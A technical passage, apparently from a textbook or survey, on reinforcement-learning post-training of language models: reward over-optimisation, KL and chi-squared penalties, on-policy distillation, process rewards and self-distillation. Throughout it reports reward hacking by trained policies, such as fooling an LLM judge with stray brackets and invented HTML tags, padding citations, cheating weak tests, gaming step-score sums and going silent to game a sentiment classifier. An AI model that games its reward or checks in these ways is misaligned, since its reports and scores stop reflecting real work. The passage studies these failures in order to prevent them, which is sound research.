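Over-optimisation is hard to measure because collecting human judgements throughout a run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which defined the true reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 comparisons judged by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

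They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, in nats, these curves fit the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

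The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. A larger a makes the early gain faster, and a larger b makes the proxy's errors cancel that gain sooner. For example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the reinforcement learning curve reaches 1.75 at 10 nats, peaks at 2.22 at 55 nats, and returns to zero, the initial policy's score, at 403 nats.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows the effect on a single prompt. The best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high but a gold score of −0.34.

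Over-optimisation was milder when the proxy reward model was larger or was trained on more comparisons. A policy five times as large started with a better score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance. The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

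Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M. In their theoretical model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If 2pM is 3,000, the logarithm is 8.0, so moving further than 8 nats can't raise the limit above 4.0 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.5.

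They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fit almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth was clearly slow. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a calculated version of the penalised optimum, without reinforcement learning. The theoretical model assumes that comparisons give no information about responses they don't include, whereas real reward models generalise, so the theoretical limit can't be used directly to set a distance for a real run.

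### Penalty or early stopping

When Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of various strengths, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given KL distance but no more gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was all error. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, where stopping training earlier would also have left it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

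If the penalty works like early stopping, a developer needs an independent evaluation of the true result to choose β, just as they would to choose the number of training steps. The KL distance at which true reward peaks depends on the proxy's errors, which cannot be inferred from β.

In later experiments, the KL penalty improved results even when training was stopped early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions, using preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. They stopped every run early based on its win rate in training. On test prompts, the penalty raised the win rate against the comparison responses from 12.8% to 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for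 the one with 3 billion.

Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which already limits each update through clipping, and they noticed that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. They also tuned the penalty strength, a setting that the runs without a penalty did not have.

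Their summarisation experiments give further evidence that a run's path matters as well as its distance. Although training with n resets has the same optimum as training with a KL coefficient of β/n, no fixed β matched the results with resets. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made no difference for the largest Qwen model in that comparison. Runs with resets also need many more training steps.

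### Checkers and language-model judges

Ackermann and colleagues also trained on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other was a score from 1 to 5, given by a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives true test accuracy.

| Reward | Policy size | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
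| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model did far worse than before training. Policies trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge by adding excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. The penalty prevented most of this damage, but accuracy was still 17 points lower than with the rule. The smaller model's gain from the penalty with the judge is within the variation between its three runs.

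A rule can also be a bad proxy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a 4-billion-parameter model that explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The program uses ten features of the situation, so the researchers can compute exactly which ones mattered. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited all ten would always pass.

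After 150 training steps, the policy cited eight features where three were enough. The flawed checker scored it at 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871. Training on the flawed checker did damage in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied.

### Why the penalty can't tell good changes from bad ones

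The KL penalty adds no information about the target, as an earlier section proved, so it can't distinguish an improvement from an exploit. The penalty on a response depends only on how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the reference model.

Suppose a coding task has tests so weak that a program can pass by recognising the test inputs. The reference model writes such a cheat once in a thousand attempts and a correct program once in a million. A policy that always cheats has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference model, and one that always writes a correct program has a divergence of 13.8. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference proportions at the optimum, so 99.9% of passing programs would be cheats at any β. A stronger penalty would make both kinds of program rarer by the same factor.

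The penalty is more useful when an exploit is rare under the reference model and good answers are common. Suppose good answers have a probability of 10%, and a trick that fools the judge has a probability of one in a million but scores 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the trick about once for every 670 good answers. At β = 0.05, it uses the trick about once for every 4.5 good answers, and at β = 0.04, the trick is 2.7 times as common as good answers. This fits the GSM8K results, because invented HTML tags are unusual in a solution to a school maths problem.

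The padded explanations are a harder case for the KL penalty. In a run with another checker that also ignored irrelevant citations, the model went from citing about six features to citing more than seven. In one run with the exact reward, it went from about five to four. Both changes start from behaviour the reference model already shows, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the increase would probably also hold back the decrease.

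### When rare errors are enormous

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that a policy can then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

For example, suppose that under the reference model, errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1 and are unrelated to true quality. A policy raises the total probability of responses with errors above t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities among those responses or among the rest.

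| Threshold t | Chance under the reference | Chance under the policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 |

True reward doesn't change. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time, and a penalty with β = 1 would subtract only 0.02 from its gain of 15. If the errors had a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150 nats.

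The theorem describes what the objective allows, but training may not find such a policy. A run of five million rollouts would sample a one-in-a-million response about five times, and would almost certainly never sample a one-in-a-trillion response. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits the effect of a huge reward, because a single outlier among eight rollouts can have an advantage of at most 2.65. A reward between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to right-or-wrong checkers, though a policy can still exploit them in the ways described above.

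Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. When they searched for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter model scored too highly, the highest-scoring one was 1.9 points above average and extremely improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by about 0.02. They didn't search all possible sequences, so a more damaging one could exist.

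Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in that case, weakening the penalty makes true reward grow without limit, provided true reward has no upper bound. Real reward models probably don't meet the independence condition, since Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores would then go to middling answers whose errors raised their scores, and stronger selection couldn't improve quality any further. Light tails rule out one kind of failure, but over-optimisation can still occur.

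### When the reference model is only an imitation

A reference model learned from human text imitates people imperfectly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that keeping a policy close to such a model doesn't keep it close to the people the model imitates. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because its training data don't rule it out. A policy that matches the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person.

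Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that predicts behaviour using every computable pattern, with more weight on simpler ones. In a situation that has never occurred before, this learner must give some weight to the person suddenly starting to maximise the reward. If describing that switch takes 20 extra bits, the weight is at least about one in a million. A policy that makes the switch then adds at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, to its total KL divergence from the learner, however long it keeps maximising the reward. This limit rises extremely slowly with more training data, because simple new situations keep occurring.

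No real model learns this way, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They set a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats on the divergence over a whole conversation instead of using a penalty.

With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the policy learned to give empty replies. The student then also gave empty replies, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The first few used most of the allowance. After that, the reference model assigned a higher probability to further empty replies, so they added less to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy gave empty replies less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat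 policy's 85% of the time.

The classifier was a crude reward, and silence was a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the theorem, but the experiment does show that a modest divergence can permanently change a conversation. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.05 allows the optimal policy to diverge by up to 20 nats. Longer conversations didn't dilute the effect, although the average divergence per token was lower. Logs should include the divergence over whole responses, because a low average per token can hide one decisive change near the start.

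Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the trusted person's behaviour assigns to it. If one of these accounts is correct, the system is always at least as close to the person as it is to this reference. When the accounts disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder as its probability of asking for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model.

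### Chi-squared and other divergences

Replacing KL with another measure of distance can penalise rare exploits more heavily, but not every replacement does. Total variation distance depends only on how much probability moves, not where it goes. Moving 1% of the probability to a one-in-a-trillion exploit incurs the same penalty as moving it to a common answer, so the best policy puts all the probability it moves on whatever has the highest proxy reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens even with a perfectly trustworthy reference model.

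Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1$$

It averages the probability ratio, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. For the three rows of the heavy-tailed example, it is about 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million. It increases as the exploits get rarer, while KL decreases.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this divergence for training on a fixed set of preferences, because it indicates how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If e is the reward model's error on a response, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

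$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|\ \le\ \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

If the typical error on the reference model's responses is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 3, the average error on the policy's responses is at most 0.2. This bound holds only if the average squared error is finite. If the chance of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the average squared error would be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence needed for the same strategy would shrink towards zero as t grew.

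*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments and found that chi-squared often gave a higher true reward than KL. It reports results for each penalty at its best strength, which a developer can find only by measuring the true reward.

The stricter chi-squared penalty also discourages the model more strongly from learning rare correct answers. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats, or a chi-squared divergence of at least 99. Starting from one in a million, the minimums are 13.8 nats and about a million. A chi-squared penalty therefore suits a run that refines common behaviour under an unreliable reward better than one that searches for rare solutions. Lambert notes that the KL penalty has remained the core regulariser in training on human preferences, while many others have appeared in research and then disappeared from the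 next generation of models.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient, which steers training towards weights where small changes barely affect the reward. They reason that many exploits depend on fine details. For example, an answer with an odd bracket earns a high score, while a nearly identical answer without it does not. In the judge experiment, the 1.5B model reached 67.8% with this method and 55.5% with the KL penalty. The method also did better than the KL penalty in the experiment with the rule, reaching 75.7%. It could fail where a whole range of bad answers scores well, as with explanations that cite too many features.

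Updating the reward model during training addresses its errors directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k stages, each with a new reward model, would add b·d·ln k to the final gold score. In the earlier example, four stages would raise the peak from 2.22 to 5.29. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as accurate near the current policy as the first was near the initial one.

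A second check can catch what the first one misses. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that combined a checker with either a preference model or a language model that judges whether a response does what the user intended. The additional model uses memory and computation throughout the run, and a policy could learn to exploit it too.

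Developers can also test a checker before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two. The checker that rewarded padding preferred the worse one 21% of the time, and its scores were too high on average. A checker that looked only at the final decision was wrong 50% of the time, no better than chance. In training, it gave nearly every rollout full marks, which left 137 of 150 steps without any signal. Where there are no formal rules like these, people would have to grade the test explanations, but a few hundred graded examples could reveal a bad checker before a model learns to exploit it.

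## Getting more information from each rollout

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per rollout, although testing the checker can make that score more reliable. To provide more, a developer has to give the learner other feedback. A stronger model can rate every token, a grader can mark each step of a solution, or the environment can return text such as an error message.

### Replacing the reference model with a teacher

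A KL penalty compares the policy with a second model at every token. If the second model is a copy of the starting model, the comparison contains nothing new about the target. If it is a stronger model, the comparison shows where the policy departs from a better one. Training on this comparison is called on-policy distillation, with the policy as the student and the stronger model as the teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, builds on earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and the developers of Qwen3. Its procedure has four steps:

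1. The student generates rollouts, and the program records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher processes each rollout in one forward pass, which gives the teacher's probability for the same tokens.
3. The program sets each token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. It makes an ordinary policy gradient update, and the loop repeats with new rollouts.

In a program that already has a KL penalty, this can be a one-line change that swaps the reference model for the teacher.

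Suppose a teacher assigns a probability of 90% to the correct answer, 408, 5% to 398, and 2.5% to each of the other two answers. When the toy policy answers 408, the advantage is ln(0.90/0.25) = +1.28. When it answers 398, the advantage is ln(0.05/0.50) = −2.30. If all eight answers in a group are 398, GRPO produces no update, but with the teacher's advantages each answer lowers the probability of 398.

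In a longer response, the advantages can also show where the reasoning went wrong. Thinking Machines describes a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

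Each token's advantage covers only that token, not its effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines found no benefit from including this effect, but Tang and Munos found that it helped when an 8B model imitated a 70B one.

### Why a teacher adds information and a copy does not

The proof that a KL penalty adds no information assumed that the training history h determines the reference model. This is true of a copy but not of a teacher, because the student's history doesn't contain the teacher's weights. Let T be the unknown teacher, y a rollout and ℓ the list of log-probabilities that the teacher gives to the rollout's N tokens. If the program records each log-probability as one of B possible values, the update g satisfies

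$$I(g;T\mid h)\ \le\ I(\ell;T\mid y,h)\ \le\ H(\ell\mid y,h)\ \le\ N\log_2 B$$

The middle terms are zero with a copy. With a teacher, the limit grows with the length of the rollout, reaching 160,000 bits for 10,000 tokens and 16-bit values. The actual amount of information is far smaller, because the student can already predict most of the teacher's probabilities, and much of the rest concerns wording.

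The limit is higher still if the teacher provides its probabilities for every possible next token. If the student always answers 398, the basic method shows only that the teacher gives this answer 5% of the time. The full distribution also shows that the teacher is more likely to answer 408. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that, in the worst case, a student given only the probabilities of its own choices needs many times more rollouts than one given the full distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the multiple can be as large as the number of possible actions, provided there are at least as many candidate students as actions and the teacher can make some of those students' responses sufficiently unlikely.

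Training on responses written by the teacher avoids this extra work, because the responses themselves show which outputs the teacher is likely to produce. But the student isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

### The claimed 50- to 100-fold saving

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath by reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, using LoRA at rank 128, and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in under 10 gradient steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation needed 7 to 10 times fewer steps and, because it also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, 50 to 100 times less compute.

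That estimate leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher. If the reinforcement learning run takes 100 units of compute, distillation takes 1 or 2, but a developer without a teacher has to run both. The experiment therefore shows how much less compute it takes to learn a strategy from a teacher than to discover it. Thinking Machines, like Sheng and colleagues, describes reinforcement learning as using much of its compute on search.

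The compute estimate is also less certain than the step count. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) points out that Thinking Machines did not report GPU-hours or running times separately for the two methods. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), GRPO with a reference model and distillation both need two forward passes and one backward pass per update. The saving must therefore come from fewer updates, shorter responses or smaller batches.

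In the Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines cites, on-policy distillation used about a tenth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800. The 1,800 almost certainly doesn't include the GPU-hours used to train the teacher.

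In its own version of that experiment, Thinking Machines raised an 8B model from 60% to 70% on the same test in about 150 steps. It estimates that supervised training on a teacher's solutions would have needed 9 times as much compute if the solutions already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them. Both estimates depend on extrapolating the supervised results from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

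Two further results show what token-level feedback makes possible:

- **Reusing one prompt:** Thinking Machines trained on 5,120 rollouts for a single mathematics problem and approximately matched the teacher's AIME score. If the problem had one correct answer, right-or-wrong scores for all those rollouts could have supplied at most log₂5,121, or 12.3 bits.
- **Stopping rollouts early:** A teacher can rate an unfinished response. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reports that cutting rollouts short reduced the time per step from 1,209 to 672 seconds for a 4B student. With a 1.7B student, accuracy after 250 steps was 29.4%, compared with 30.1% for full rollouts.

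### When the student stops catching up

The teacher in the Thinking Machines comparison was unusually easy to imitate because it started from the same weights as the student. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared such teachers with larger models over 200 updates. The last column shows how much of the initial accuracy gap between student and teacher the training closed.

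| Student and task | Teacher | Largest fall in distillation loss | Accuracy gain, points | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | The student after more RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | The student after more RL | 96.3% | 12.0 | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 15.6% |
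| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B after RL on maths | 65.1% | 22.8 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

With larger teachers, the student stopped improving while it was still far from matching them. The initial distance between student and teacher doesn't explain this, since the two code runs started at similar losses, 0.120 and 0.136, but only the first fell almost to zero. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradient weakened early in the failing runs they examined, but they couldn't establish why. Supervised training on the teacher's responses first didn't improve the final accuracy in either of the two cases they tested.

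A larger teacher can still be the better choice. The biggest gain in the table, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though the student closed less than half the gap to that teacher.

A teacher's ratings can also be less useful at some tokens than at others. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable later in the student's rollout. In a small simulation, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that training was unstable when the teacher's probability was spread across many tokens.

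On-policy distillation has spread despite these problems. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it or a similar method. *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL* (Tang, 2025) provides scripts for reproducing the method in another training library.

An earlier version of the student can also be a useful teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model brought the score back to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge of the documents. The teacher has no information beyond the original weights, but the student can learn from it because the student lost some of that information during this training.

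### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward can be useful even when no stronger model exists. If a grader marks each of S steps right or wrong, the scores for one rollout can carry up to S bits of information. Grading steps can also put that information in a form that a policy gradient can use, which may matter more than the number of bits.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a parity problem. The input is a list of values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at k hidden positions. The model can solve it by multiplying pairs of these values, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes three steps when k is eight.

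If a process reward grades every product, a one-layer transformer can learn all the steps in a single large update. With only a final reward, learning is extremely hard. Any two different sets of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a set with only one wrong position does no better than a random guess. The average gradient is therefore almost the same whichever set is correct. Its variance across the possible targets is inversely proportional to the number of targets, which is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for 100 input values.

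The final scores contain enough information to solve the problem. There are only two possible answers, so each score reveals the correct one for that input. Slightly more than 100 random inputs would usually be enough to find the hidden positions by solving linear equations, but a policy gradient can't extract the solution this way. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu likewise proved that process rewards that check each token can avoid an exponential search.

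In this result, the grader marks a step correct if it follows from what the model wrote before, even if an earlier step was wrong. If the grader instead compares every step with a fixed solution, the model may have to learn the steps one at a time, because later grades become useful only once the earlier steps are right.

The theorem assumes a perfect grader and a transformer whose structure lets each step use only the results of the previous one, conditions that rarely hold in real tasks. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of process reward, including rules, judgements by language models and entropy-based measures. None worked for any of its three model sizes on either dataset, and the few plausible signals were specific to one task.

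### How policies exploit step scores

When no program can check a step, developers often train a process reward model to estimate the probability that the step is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labels for individual steps are expensive and that the model may reward steps that merely look plausible.

The way a program combines the scores can create further problems. Adding up the estimated probabilities rewards padding, since ten good steps at 95% earn 9.5 but forty padded steps at 90% earn 36. Adding up their logarithms instead rewards having fewer steps. Ten steps at 95% earn −0.51, one step earns −0.05, and a response with no steps earns the maximum of 0.

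Policies have found exploits of both kinds. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that kept adding steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and others that reduced every solution to a single step under a different formula. Another policy failed the problem it was given, then appended an already solved problem and received full marks. Adding steps also ruined the runs with step scores in Gernitis's experiment on adapter rank.

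In *Stop Summation* (2025), one policy learned to put everything into one very long step, and another replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Adding a checker's score for the final answer helped, but a run that gave the process rewards double weight still collapsed at training step 365. A developer who uses learned process rewards should therefore keep a reliable outcome reward and log the number of steps per response.

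### Using written feedback

Many environments produce more information than training uses. When a program crashes, for example, the error message may give the line number and the input that caused the crash. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) turn such feedback into advantages for individual tokens with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

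The policy first attempts a question x, and the environment returns feedback f. The program then gives the same model both the question and the feedback, and recalculates its probabilities along the original attempt. The advantage of a possible next token v is

$$A(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where y_{<t} is the attempt up to that point. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback, the model lowered the probability of the part of the code that included n and left most of the other tokens almost unchanged.

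The model acts as its own teacher, but the new information comes from the feedback, whose entropy limits the information per rollout. In the toy example, grading the answer 398 gives the observer 1 bit on average, while the message "expected 408, got 398" gives all 1.75 missing bits.

On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts. A version that averaged SDPO's advantages over each response, giving every token the same value, still beat GRPO but did worse than SDPO with separate values for each token. Both the extra information and its assignment to particular tokens therefore seem to have helped.

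After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% when the feedback was error messages alone, 42.6% when it was a correct solution from the same group of rollouts, and 48.3% when it was both. Including the original attempt in the prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5% and reduced the variety of the policy's answers.

SDPO can also run when the environment returns only scores, by using a correct rollout as feedback on the wrong ones. This adds no information beyond the scores, so any improvement has to come from using them better. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. However, about 70% of that lead came from one of the ten comparisons, and GRPO did better in three.

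### Whether self-distillation teaches reasoning

The programming result may not show how well SDPO works on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues appear to have trained and tested on the same 131 problems, using half of the final tests during training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) re-examined SDPO and a related method on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It found that the gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems and came mostly from overfitting or the transfer of existing reasoning habits.

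The student may learn to rely on information it won't have later. If the feedback includes the answer 408, the self-teacher may favour writing 408 immediately, and the student may learn to state an answer without working it out. *DemoPSD* (2026) calls this privileged information leakage. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that showing the self-teacher a full solution harms models already trained to reason at length, but that a critique of the specific error helps.

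The model also has to understand the feedback. SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) notes that finding a mistake can itself require reasoning, which a self-teacher can't do if it only rates existing tokens. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) instead has the model write a second attempt after reading the feedback, then trains it to produce such answers on the first attempt. This gives the model room to reason but requires generating more text.

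### Comparing the options

In the table, N is the number of tokens in a rollout, S is the number of steps, and B is the number of values each recorded log-probability can take.

| Option | Upper limit per rollout | Source of the information | Extra compute | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong outcome reward | 1 bit | Checker | None beyond the check | No update when all scores in a group agree |
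| Right-or-wrong process rewards | S bits | Step checker or learned grader | Grading every step, plus training a learned grader | Policy exploits the grader or the number of steps |
| Teacher's probability for each sampled token | N log₂B bits | Teacher model | One teacher forward pass, plus the cost of obtaining the teacher | Student stalls or copies the teacher's errors |
| Written feedback with a self-teacher | Entropy of the feedback | Environment or critic | One extra forward pass, plus producing the feedback | Student relies on information it won't have later |

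The limits apply to how much information a method could receive, so they don't rank the methods by performance. The extra forward pass for self-distillation usually adds little time. In agent training, *What and When to Distill* (2026) measured 282.3 seconds per step for SDPO combined with GRPO, compared with 255.5 for GRPO alone.

On-policy distillation is the obvious first choice for a developer who has a good teacher from the same model family. Without such a teacher, error messages are worth trying before a learned process reward, because the environment already produces them and they are harder for the policy to manipulate. Either way, the developer should test the model on problems not used in training.

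### The limit of a teacher's knowledge

Distillation can pass on only what the teacher knows. Suppose the student learns from a teacher alone, with no checker. Let h₀ be everything the student's developer knew at the start, and R the target as before. By the data processing inequality, all the updates in the run together satisfy

$$I(g_1,\dots,g_n;R\mid h_0)\ \le\ I(T;R\mid h_0)$$

If the teacher is a copy of the student that was trained on 320,000 right-or-wrong scores, it can pass on at most 320,000 bits about the target. Distillation may transfer those bits faster but can't add any. A larger teacher may contain more information because it was trained on other data, though the student may be unable to reproduce all of it.

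The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher considers likely, but the teacher can consider a wrong answer likely. If a teacher gave the wrong answer 398 a probability of 90%, distillation would move the toy policy towards 398, and the loss would fall.

The student needs another source of information to outperform the teacher. LMSYS (2026) describes a training system that can use the teacher's ratings alone or add them to a task reward. With the task reward, a checker can still reward correct answers to which the teacher gives a low probability. Self-distillation can also improve on the starting model, because the environment supplies new feedback on every attempt. In the SDPO run with both error messages and correct solutions, the self-teacher initially solved 42.5% of the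 problems, and the student trained from it reached 48.3%.
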